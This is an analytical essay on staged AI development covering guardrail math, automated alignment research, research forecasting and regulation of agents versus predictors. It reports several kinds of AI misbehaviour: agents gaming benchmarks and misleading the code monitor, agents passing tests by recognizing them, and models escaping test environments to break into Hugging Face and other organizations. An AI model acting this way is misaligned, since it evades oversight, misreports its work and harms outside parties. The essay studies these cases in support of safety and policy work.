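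With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to one, it rejected few levers and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The game has 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about one in 20,000. Settings that give a strong guarantee therefore make the agent nearly useless, even in a game small enough for a computer to track every theory.

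That result is discouraging for the bound as a working safety device. The bound is more useful for thinking about guardrails, because it shows that averaging can hide a minority theory that is right about the danger. Designers might use the cautious version for a few kinds of irreversible harm and the average for everything else. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that having a mentor demonstrate harmless actions might stop the guardrail from blocking so many of them.

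### Searching through a million plans

Suppose the planner considers a million plans for the hospital's computers, and 1% of them, or 10,000, would harm patients. A check that misses 1% of the harmful plans approves 100 of them. If it also approves all 990,000 harmless plans, only about one approved plan in 10,000 is harmful, so a plan picked at random from those approved would be fairly safe.

However, the planner takes the plan with the highest predicted chance of success rather than a random one, and harmful plans may score well because they skip precautions. If one in 10,000 harmless plans reaches the top scores but one in ten harmful plans does, the top group contains 99 harmless plans and 10 harmful ones. The chance of ending up with a harmful plan is then about 9%, roughly 900 times the chance with a random choice. This can happen even though nobody in the example intends harm and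 the predictor has no hidden goal, because the search selects for high scores and some of the harmful plans that the check missed score highly.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this kind of over-optimization is the thing to avoid. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, one model would both plan and act as the guardrail, answering different questions, so that the two would not work against each other. This removes the danger of training a clever planner against a weaker check, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that both uses share. If the network has wrongly learned that the patient monitors run on a separate system, it will rate a plan that restarts their server as quick when planning and as safe when acting as the guardrail.

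A separate check is better at catching such mistakes. If a second check also missed 1% of harmful plans, independently of the first, only about one of the 10,000 harmful plans would be likely to pass both. Lu and Bengio recommend adding controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor, such as ordinary software rules and outside verification. This seems wise even if a single model handles both planning and safety.

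### A thousand chances to go wrong

Errors also build up when an agent acts for a long time. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 100,000 actions a year and 1% of them would do harm. That makes 1,000 harmful proposals. If each has a 0.1% chance of passing the guardrail, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The lever game shows the same effect. Even a guardrail that used the true chance of an explosion led to a high death rate when it allowed any pull with a risk of up to 10%. If each of the 25 pulls carried a 10% risk, the agent would die in about 93% of games.

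To bring the hospital's figure down to 1%, the guardrail would have to miss only about one harmful proposal in 100,000. Designers could apply the fixed risk budget from *Safety from Honesty* to actions as well as answers, but a year's budget would allow very little risk per action, so the agent would have to give up many useful actions.

Stopping the agent early is less burdensome. If people switch it off and investigate after the guardrail has blocked ten proposals, the chance that a harmful one gets through before then is only about 1%. But false alarms count towards the ten. If the guardrail wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, even an agent that never proposed anything harmful would reach ten blocks about every five weeks, which a hospital could probably tolerate.

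Assuming independence can make the figures too high or too low. If a predictor always gives the same answer to the same question, an agent can't get a blocked harmful action approved by proposing it again. But a single blind spot in the predictor could let through every harmful action of a certain kind.

Several agents can cause harm together even if each is safe alone, as Franco and Gershenson also point out. One agent might schedule repairs to the hospital's backup generator for Sunday morning, while another schedules a test that cuts the main power at the same time. A guardrail that checks each proposal in isolation would approve both.

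### Margins, refusals and smaller searches

Designers can leave a margin for error. If the predictor's estimates are usually within two percentage points of the right answer and the limit on harm is 5%, the guardrail can block anything with an estimate above 3%. This kind of caution may not limit a planner much. Suppose a stricter check wrongly blocks half of the harmless plans but misses only one harmful plan in 10,000. The planner still has 495,000 harmless plans to choose from, and about one harmful plan gets through instead of 100.

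People measure the predictor's typical error on the questions they usually ask, but *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions. A search through a million plans is likely to come across such questions. Designers should therefore measure the error on the plans that such searches select, where it is likely to be larger.

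Bengio's main reply is that the predictor should also estimate how reliable its answer is, and that the system should reject any question whose answer is unreliable. This will help with unfamiliar plans if the predictor detects that they are unfamiliar. But the same network produces both the answer and the reliability estimate, so both can be wrong at once.

When a predictor withholds an answer, usually nothing happens. *Safety from Honesty* notes that an agent also needs a cautious default action or policy for when it is refused permission to act. If the guardrail refuses before a patch installation begins, the hospital can easily wait until the next day. But if it refuses when half the machines have the patch and can no longer communicate with the rest, stopping may be worse than continuing. The guardrail would therefore have to check the whole plan, including the points at which the agent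 could safely stop.

Limiting the search addresses the problem more directly. Considering 1,000 plans instead of a million reduces the chance that any harmful plan passes the original check from near certainty to about 10%. The planner could also choose at random from the best 1% of approved plans instead of taking the top one, though the hospital would get a slightly worse plan. That group contains about 9,900 plans, of which at most 100 can be harmful, so the chance of picking a harmful one is at most about 1%.

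An extreme version allows only actions that people already believe to be safe. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes the same restriction for the answers of a question-answering AI. The hospital's agent might be allowed only to install approved patches between midnight and 4 a.m. Such an agent would be fairly safe, but it could no longer find a solution nobody had thought of, which is much of the reason for building a planner on a powerful predictor.

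Even a limited search has to be safe every night. At the worst-case rate of 1% a night, the random choice would have about a 97% chance of leading to at least one harmful plan within a year. The hospital would need a much better check, or a person to review each plan before the loop carries it out. Reviewing one plan a night is not much work, but the planner would then be a tool again, because it couldn't act without a person's approval.

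## What has AI contributed to alignment research so far, and did it have to act?

A person usually has time to approve each step of research, but most laboratories have chosen agents, which propose ideas, run the experiments themselves and try again. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs faults in language models with very little human help.

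Staged development assumes that a safe predictor can be strong enough to advance alignment research. The success of agents neither confirms nor refutes this, because much of an agent's work is reading, proposing and forecasting, which a system could do without acting. Testing the assumption requires knowing which parts of each result depended on action.

### Ten failures, five agents

The most detailed test comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They did the work during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure:

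- sycophancy, or giving up a true answer because the user believes something else
- jailbreaks, in which a model obeys a harmful request in disguise
- prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or claims that the given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
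- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the agents tried to repair one small language model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where all five could read it.

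If a model passes 40% of a benchmark before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method had to help on every benchmark, because one without any improvement would bring the mean to zero. A small improvement on one benchmark also lowers the mean sharply. For example, fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08 have a geometric mean of 0.27, compared with an ordinary average of 0.36. The method also had to leave the model about as good as before at mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

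For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The researchers then tried a leading method for each failure on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and the improvement held. The repaired models also did better for almost every failure on Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only taught the models to pass particular tests.

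### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had published on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the people closed 20%.

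The people, however, handed in one proposal for the research team to implement and never saw a result, whereas the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck raises it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives.

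On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea. If they tried 150 methods at an even pace over 48 hours, they had tried roughly 20 by then, compared with about four human ideas per failure. This suggests that their first proposals were often no better than the best human idea, and that they got ahead by seeing results, making more attempts, or both.

The agents' proposals stayed close to the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference over 30 runs. A system that only answers questions could probably have suggested most of these methods after reading the same papers.

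### Who has to start the run?

Reading the literature, choosing a method and writing its code all produce text. Only starting the training run required action, and the agents then needed its result before they proposed the next method. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. The agents closed 17.1% of the gap without the shared results, compared with 23.3% with them, and 20.7% without the survey of published methods, compared with 29.4% with it. Cutting off the internet made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the information the agents were given seems to have mattered more than their freedom to use the internet.

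A person could have read each method and its code before starting the run. If each review took 15 minutes, 150 methods would take 37.5 hours, or most of a working week, compared with two days for the agents alone. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so the reviews would cost about $5,600. Five agents at $4 an hour cost about $960 for the full 48 hours. Human approval would make the work slower and several times as expensive, but a laboratory could afford it.

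The tool in this arrangement writes programs, whereas Scientist AI's Predictor only returns probabilities. Another system could write the programs and the Predictor could estimate what each would do, to avoid the dangers of using the Predictor to generate text.

Chen and colleagues came closer to this in an early experiment on a large model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and allowed it to create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best one scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent's main product was a document that people could check before anyone trained on it. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples, which one person could read in 40 hours at a minute each. The result covers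 only the ten failures, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

All these experiments had a score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents questions without a score, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each was the central question of its paper. One was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further money for graphics processors and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded what the agent wrote.

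The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. Both reviewers found the writing nearly impenetrable.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

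The agents showed poor judgement. The one working on personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours. Neither agent used half of its budget for the model. They also obtained reviews from other AI systems, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. Their own AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of the fifteen rounds.

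A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on one of the questions in nearly all the same ways. Two questions are a small sample, though. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Developers have since released stronger models.

So the agents succeeded at the part that a predictor can't do but failed at parts that don't require action, where a good adviser might have helped. Someone reading a one-page daily report would have learned by the second day that the personas agent had dropped two of its three methods. Nobody tested whether advice would have saved either paper, and a system that forecasts experiments well might still be poor at judging which ones are worth doing.

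### Predicting which idea will work

Several teams have tested forecasts of research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to read descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and predict which did better on a set of benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 pairs from published papers and let it consult older papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Other leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with the same older papers.

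On 45 pairs from language research, the system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the majority view of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 27, two fewer than the system, although the researchers picked those experts by their scores on the same questions.

Unpublished ideas make a better test because their results can't have been in the training data. The system was right on 21 of 33 unpublished pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence.

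Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar accuracy from a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. After training on past results, it chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. In both studies the extra training rewarded only accuracy about past results, so a predictor could be trained the same way. But Wen and colleagues built their system from GPT-4.1, which was already a chatbot model, so it isn't a predictor without goals.

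Knowing how large an improvement will be also helps researchers choose experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time, but its forecasts accounted for only about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, the idea ranked first by a forecaster with that R² achieves on average 70% (√R²) of the best idea's gain. Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for 94% of the variation on one task and 39% on another. All five models underestimated large effects. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such forecasts can help researchers decide which experiments to run first but can't replace running them. Half of the changes were attempts to make the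 program worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess than in ordinary research.

Records of earlier experiments improve the forecasts a great deal. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments that had used about 172,000 GPU hours, and measured how well a model's ranking of new experiments matched the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Records from the same kind of experiment raised Claude Opus 5's score from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other kinds of pretraining experiment raised the match from 0.63 to 0.73. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with records did better than the strongest without them.

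This favors predictors, since they can read experimental records without acting. But somebody has to run the experiments that produce those records, and there will be few records about a kind of agent that nobody has built.

*MLE-World* (2026) describes a small model trained to forecast that is more accurate than large general models and uses at most one-thirteenth of their computing time. *TasteVal* (2026) finds that models have closed half the gap between a crude forecast and the best possible one, and extrapolates that they will close 90% of it by October 2030. That date is a rough guess, because trends in AI have often changed speed.

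Forecasters also need to recognize which of their predictions are unreliable. *SciPredict* (2026) covers 405 questions from physics, biology and chemistry. Human experts' accuracy was about 5% on results they considered unpredictable without an experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Some models were more accurate overall than the experts but could not tell which of their predictions were reliable. Bengio's plan to reject questions whose answers are unreliable depends on this ability.

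Outside research, language models forecast world events. Mule and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as approaching that of human crowds, though Bansal and colleagues note that the models tend to hedge towards 50%. Proofs that software can check are an even clearer case of a useful answer that requires no action. So far, such proofs have little bearing on failures such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks score such failures by comparing answers or having another model grade them, and neither method produces a proof that software could check.

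### Forecasting a model's faults before anyone trains it

*Alignment Forecasting* tests a forecaster on a task close to one a predictor would do in staged development. Training a model on data with a narrow flaw, such as flattering business advice, sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely. Developers normally discover this after training. The forecaster reads the data before training and estimates the probability that training on it will make a given failure significantly more common.

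Leading models did this badly when the researchers just asked them, with several near chance. A more elaborate forecaster did better. One model investigates the data, and another rates how strongly and how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines the ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how the model being trained behaved beforehand. Given one case in which the failure emerged and one in which it didn't, this forecaster gives the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. The researchers developed it on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, with data sets that were also new to it. Designers would similarly need a forecaster developed on known systems to work on a more capable one.

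The forecaster isn't accurate enough to rely on yet. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad cases, it classified 69.7% correctly. In the original test set, only about 22% of cases went wrong. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds, about 11% of the cases it clears will still go wrong. That halves the risk, but about 30% of good cases will set off a false alarm.

The researchers also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data. The models then chose fewer bad answers on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. All the training runs used about 1,000 examples, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger runs companies use to make new models.

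### A project in five parts

Splitting research into its parts shows where a predictor would be enough and where people would have to step in.

| Part of the project | What AI has done | Does the system need to act? | Time it would take people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Little; people chose it in both agent studies | No | Unmeasured |
| Proposing ideas | Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, mostly close to published ones | No | Up to 8 hours per idea for the human researchers |
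| Predicting results | Wen and colleagues' system picked the better of two ideas 77% of the time | No | 9 minutes per pair for an expert, with worse accuracy |
| Running experiments | Agents ran hundreds with almost no help | Yes, unless people do it | Perhaps 15 minutes to approve a finished program; about 100 hours to carry out an idea by hand |
| Judging results | Programs score benchmarks; agents misjudged their own papers | No | Almost none with a benchmark; days to review a paper in depth |

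The 100-hour figure comes from the unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' test, which took researchers 103.4 hours each to carry out. At that rate, 150 ideas would take one person almost eight years. If a predictor narrowed them down to the best ten, the work would take about six months, though an imperfect predictor would sometimes discard the best idea. If a tool also wrote the programs and people only approved them, the ten would take two and a half hours of human time.

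The time lost by avoiding agents therefore depends mostly on who writes the code, rather than on who approves each run. Approval matters even less for long experiments, since fifteen minutes of review adds 50% to a 30-minute training run but only about 0.3% to a three-day run. Chen and colleagues expect the harder alignment failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. Those failures would be slow to study in any case, and a good forecast of which experiment to run would save the most time.

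### Using agents to align agents

The case for agents is mainly about speed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up when AI models already help develop their successors. According to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, promising research directions far outnumber the people available to work on them. If companies let agents work day and night on capabilities while safety researchers approve one experiment at a time, safety will probably fall behind. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a forum essay, adds that automated researchers could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI systems, including ways to catch a system that hides its aims, so early agents might make later ones safer to use.

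An agent may bias the research that people rely on to control it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the 39 attempts became a method that the researchers reported. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their two projects.

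These numbers are fairly reassuring about the agents of 2026, which Chen and colleagues say were not trying hard to avoid detection, but less so about more capable agents. Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that approved their code, so the two could share a blind spot. A rule did forbid training data from the agent itself or a stronger model, which blocks one way an agent could pass its traits to the model it was repairing.

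Research can also go wrong without any cheating. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated work on these tasks may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which could lead developers to confidently release a misaligned system. This objection also applies to a predictor's advice, since a system without goals can still make such errors.

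Chen and colleagues call the ten failures comparatively safe to automate because repairs can be checked against benchmarks. The hardest parts of alignment have no such benchmark. People using a predictor there would be the slowest step, partly because they would have to work out whether its answers were right, but they would have to do the same with an agent.

The two approaches may be combined. Chen and colleagues themselves ask for forecasters that predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, and others that use failures in one generation of models to predict new failures in the next. Agents would then run the experiments a predictor chose. This would speed up research but give up the protection that staged development gets from keeping agents out of the design work.

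### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have tested the same model on the same alignment problem both as an agent and as a tool whose experiments people approve and start. Chen and colleagues' set-up would suit this comparison. Researchers could approve each run in one group and let the agents work alone in another, then report how much of the gap each group closed, how many days it took and how many hours of human attention it needed. A third group could consist of people working without AI who can see their scores and try again. Its results would show how much of the agents' lead came from repeated attempts.

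The rate of hidden bias is also unknown, because the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. Researchers could plant known flaws in some of the agents' work and see how many the monitor finds, but planted flaws may be easier to spot than those a capable agent would choose.

The strongest results in forecasting research come from general language models, sometimes with extra training. The largest gap is that none comes from a predictor whose developers kept the effects of its answers out of training from the start. Such a predictor might forecast just as well, since the extra training that helped most rewarded only accuracy. But it might do worse if the ability to understand a research proposal depends heavily on the training that made these models useful assistants.

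## Can developers be held to building predictors before agents?

Companies already sell general agents, including Claude Opus 4.8, which ran most of the alignment experiments in Chen and colleagues' study. It is therefore too late to follow the original plan for staged development, in which developers build no agents until they have used a predictor to learn how to make them safe. Developers could still hold back stronger agents while predictors catch up.

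Work on predictors has far less funding than AI development at large technology companies. LawZero had raised nearly $30 million when Bengio launched it in June 2025. TIME compared this with the roughly $200 billion that large technology companies had spent on AI the year before, about 6,700 times as much. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), LawZero had 15 staff and enough money for about 18 months, or until roughly the end of 2026.

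In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada (LawZero, 2026). That is about US$216 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). But the companies have raised their spending too, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Even if LawZero spent the full amount in one year, these four companies would spend about $3,400 for every dollar it spent.

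Staging needs only one good predictor, so LawZero doesn't have to match an entire industry. But the predictor must be strong enough to judge what the best agents propose, and those agents are improving quickly. In a late-2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because he now expects things to go wrong sooner. LawZero's researchers hope to show that a different training method does not lead systems to cheat and hide it.

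### Why each developer would rather go first

In an email of 25 May 2011, from his published exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn asked what would happen if several groups each ran a tool AGI. He expected "enormous strategic pressure" on them to improve their tool's predictions, sabotage their rivals and reduce the time the tool spent waiting for a person. Removing that wait turns a tool into an agent. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it mattered much, because he expected the first reckless owner to win before there was a contest.

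AI developers are now competing with one another. Suppose two companies, A and B, dominate the market. If both sell only predictors, each earns $10 billion a year. If one sells agents while the other sells only predictors, the first earns $20 billion and the second earns $2 billion. If both sell agents, each earns $14 billion. But agents can cause accidents, and each company that sells them adds $5 billion a year to both companies' expected losses. The table shows each company's annual earnings minus these losses, in billions of dollars.

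| | B sells only predictors | B sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| A sells only predictors | A 10, B 10 | A −3, B 15 |
| A sells agents | A 15, B −3 | A 4, B 4 |

A makes more money by selling agents, whatever B does. It makes $15 billion instead of $10 billion if B waits, and makes $4 billion instead of losing $3 billion if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both sell agents and make $4 billion each, although each would have made $10 billion if both had waited. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which neither company pays for.

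If predictors quickly became useful enough to raise each company's earnings to $16 billion when both wait, moving first would no longer be more profitable. A company might still move first out of fear, because it would lose money if it waited while the other sold agents. That fear would disappear if customers kept buying $10 billion of predictors from a company whose rival sold agents. The company would then have $5 billion left, compared with $4 billion if it followed its rival, so it would do better to wait whatever the other did.

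A predictor that is easy to convert into an agent can also deter a rival from moving first. A simple master program can do the conversion, so a company that waited could follow its rival within a week. The rival would then make about $4.2 billion that year instead of $10 billion, because it would have the market to itself for only a week. If following took more than about six and a half months, moving first would pay within the year.

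This deterrent works only if the other company notices. A developer could keep selling predictions to the public and use its agents only internally, for its own research. The easier the conversion is, the less outsiders can see of it. Companies can agree to wait, but without inspections each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement.

### What a regulator could measure

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* paper co-written by Bengio, comes closest to turning staged development into law. It proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and tightly controlling the resources needed to build them. The definition covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans it expects to serve a goal better over a long time. A predictor would stay legal because it isn't designed to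 prefer any plan.

Michael Cohen explained how regulators might do this in a September 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus for the Center for AI Policy Podcast. They would list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate how much computing power and what kind of training could produce them. Systems that purely imitate people could be exempt, because Cohen doesn't expect them to aim at anything far beyond what people do. He accepted that the rule would stop some harmless agents, and said governments should relax it once researchers know how to make the agents it covers safe.

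The word "designed" is the weak point. If a company puts a ten-line loop around a legal predictor, the combination may be a long-term planning agent, but an inspector who looks only at the predictor's training will find nothing wrong. Cohen also told Kraus that somebody might retrain an imitator to pursue a new goal and bring out abilities it had never shown. A regulator would therefore have to know what companies run in their data centres as well as what they train there.

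The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a broader set of rules in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he proposes making everyone who builds or runs such a system strictly liable for the harm it does, whether or not they were careless, with personal criminal liability in some cases. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. A driverless car would be exempt because it is narrow, and a powerful predictor would be exempt because it is passive.

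Liability would change the incentives in the two-company example. If each seller of agents expected to pay another $10 billion a year for harm to outsiders, moving first would leave it with $5 billion instead of the $10 billion it could make by waiting. If its rival had already moved, waiting would still be better, because the company would lose $3 billion instead of $6 billion. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or kills the people it would owe, so Aguirre also wants judges to be able to halt dangerous work and developers to have to earn licences before they build or release the strongest systems.

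Whether a system is passive depends on how a company connects it, and the company can change that in an afternoon. Aguirre would also have companies report how much computation their models use, starting at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. These reports would show that a predictor is being used heavily, but not whether a person reads its answers. For example, if one answer from a large predictor takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, a program that queries it 1,000 times a second in a loop would just reach the reporting threshold, but so would a service whose customers ask 1,000 questions a second.

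Limits on computing power are easier to enforce. Only a few companies make the necessary chips, and chips can contain locks that require a new licence after a certain amount of computing. Aguirre would start with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for the total computing behind any output and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running a model. He acknowledges that the caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets faster, and that better algorithms may make a lower cap necessary. Bengio told CBS News that the most urgent place to stop the advance is the computing used to train the next generation, which takes up most of the total.

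A plain cap on computing doesn't distinguish predictors from agents, though, and it may hurt the staged plan. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing, and a cap would stop LawZero at the same point as everyone else. A regulator could set a higher cap for predictors. But if a company trained a predictor with 10²⁷ FLOP and then used another 1% to reward it for results, the second step would take only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company reported honestly, that step would still be counted in the model's total. A company that wanted to hide it would have to conceal far less computing than one that trained an agent from the beginning.

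A 2025 position paper, *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, points to a measure that tracks the distinction between predictors and agents much more closely. An inspector could read a system's logs and count how many actions it takes between human approvals. A predictor that people consult would score zero, and the hospital's patching loop would score the number of patches it installs overnight. A company could cheat by employing someone to press "approve" every two seconds, so the regulator would also have to check how long people spend on each decision.

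| Rule | What a regulator would measure | Does it treat a predictor differently? | How a conversion could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on capable long-term planning agents | Purpose of the design, dangerous abilities, computing and training method | Yes | A loop added after inspection, or secret retraining |
| Liability for autonomy, generality and intelligence together | All three properties, plus computing used | Yes, if the developer shows that it is passive | Passive in public, connected to tools inside the company |
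| Cap on computing | FLOP in training and use | No | Nothing to hide below the cap |
| Limits on unapproved actions | Logs of actions and approvals | Yes | False logs, or approval without review |

The cap is the crudest of these rules and the only one an outsider could enforce without trusting the developer's account of what its system does. I expect a workable law would need both a cap to keep any hidden agent from being too powerful and inspections to decide which systems may come near that limit.

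### A gate between the stages

Holding developers to this order also requires a test they must pass before they move on to agents, somebody to judge the result and a consequence for failing. A framework under discussion in the United States in 2026 would require CAISI, a government centre that evaluates AI, to test strong models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish in time, the requirement would not stop the release.

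The test is the hardest part. Engineers might put an agent in a simulated world and watch whether it tries to escape. Cohen told Kraus that this could work for years, and produce hundreds of papers, until an agent recognized the test and behaved well to pass it. Bengio similarly compares today's systems to drivers who slow down only where they know there is a speed detector.

Counting failures doesn't work for catastrophes either. Suppose people would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an agent causes a catastrophe. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is no higher than that, engineers would have to run about 30,000 similar agents for a year without a catastrophe, and the test itself would expose people to the risk.

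In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of his essay, Aguirre asks for an estimate of how likely the agent is to exceed its limits, and for a reason to believe that estimate. A predictor could help to supply both. Before each new agent, regulators could have the predictor forecast how often a weaker agent will resist shutdown, cheat or leave its permitted computers, then compare the forecasts with what happens. The forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* is much too inaccurate for this purpose. The gate would also need a required score, set in advance. Otherwise the first stage would either end whenever a developer lost patience or continue indefinitely.

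Whoever judges whether a developer has passed the gate has to see how the system was trained. Companies guard this information closely, and few people outside them could make sense of it. In September 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called for a world institution to oversee the industry independently of the companies, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*. Such a body could do the judging if governments gave it the right to inspect.

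A company would have to get permission before the training run, or at least before it connects the trained model to tools. Requiring permission only before sale would be too late, because an agent can do damage before then. Aguirre's chip licences would let a regulator enforce a refusal by withholding the next licence.

### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its models broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. A requirement that applied only when models were sold would not have prevented these incidents, because they all happened during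 testing.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union's AI Office as well as to the public, and that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Regulators can use incident reports to decide where to put a gate, but the reports arrive only after an agent has gone wrong.

Both companies then paused some of their work. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The pauses mainly affected training that rewards results, which is not used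 to train predictors. Neither company presented them as a way to allow time for work on predictors.

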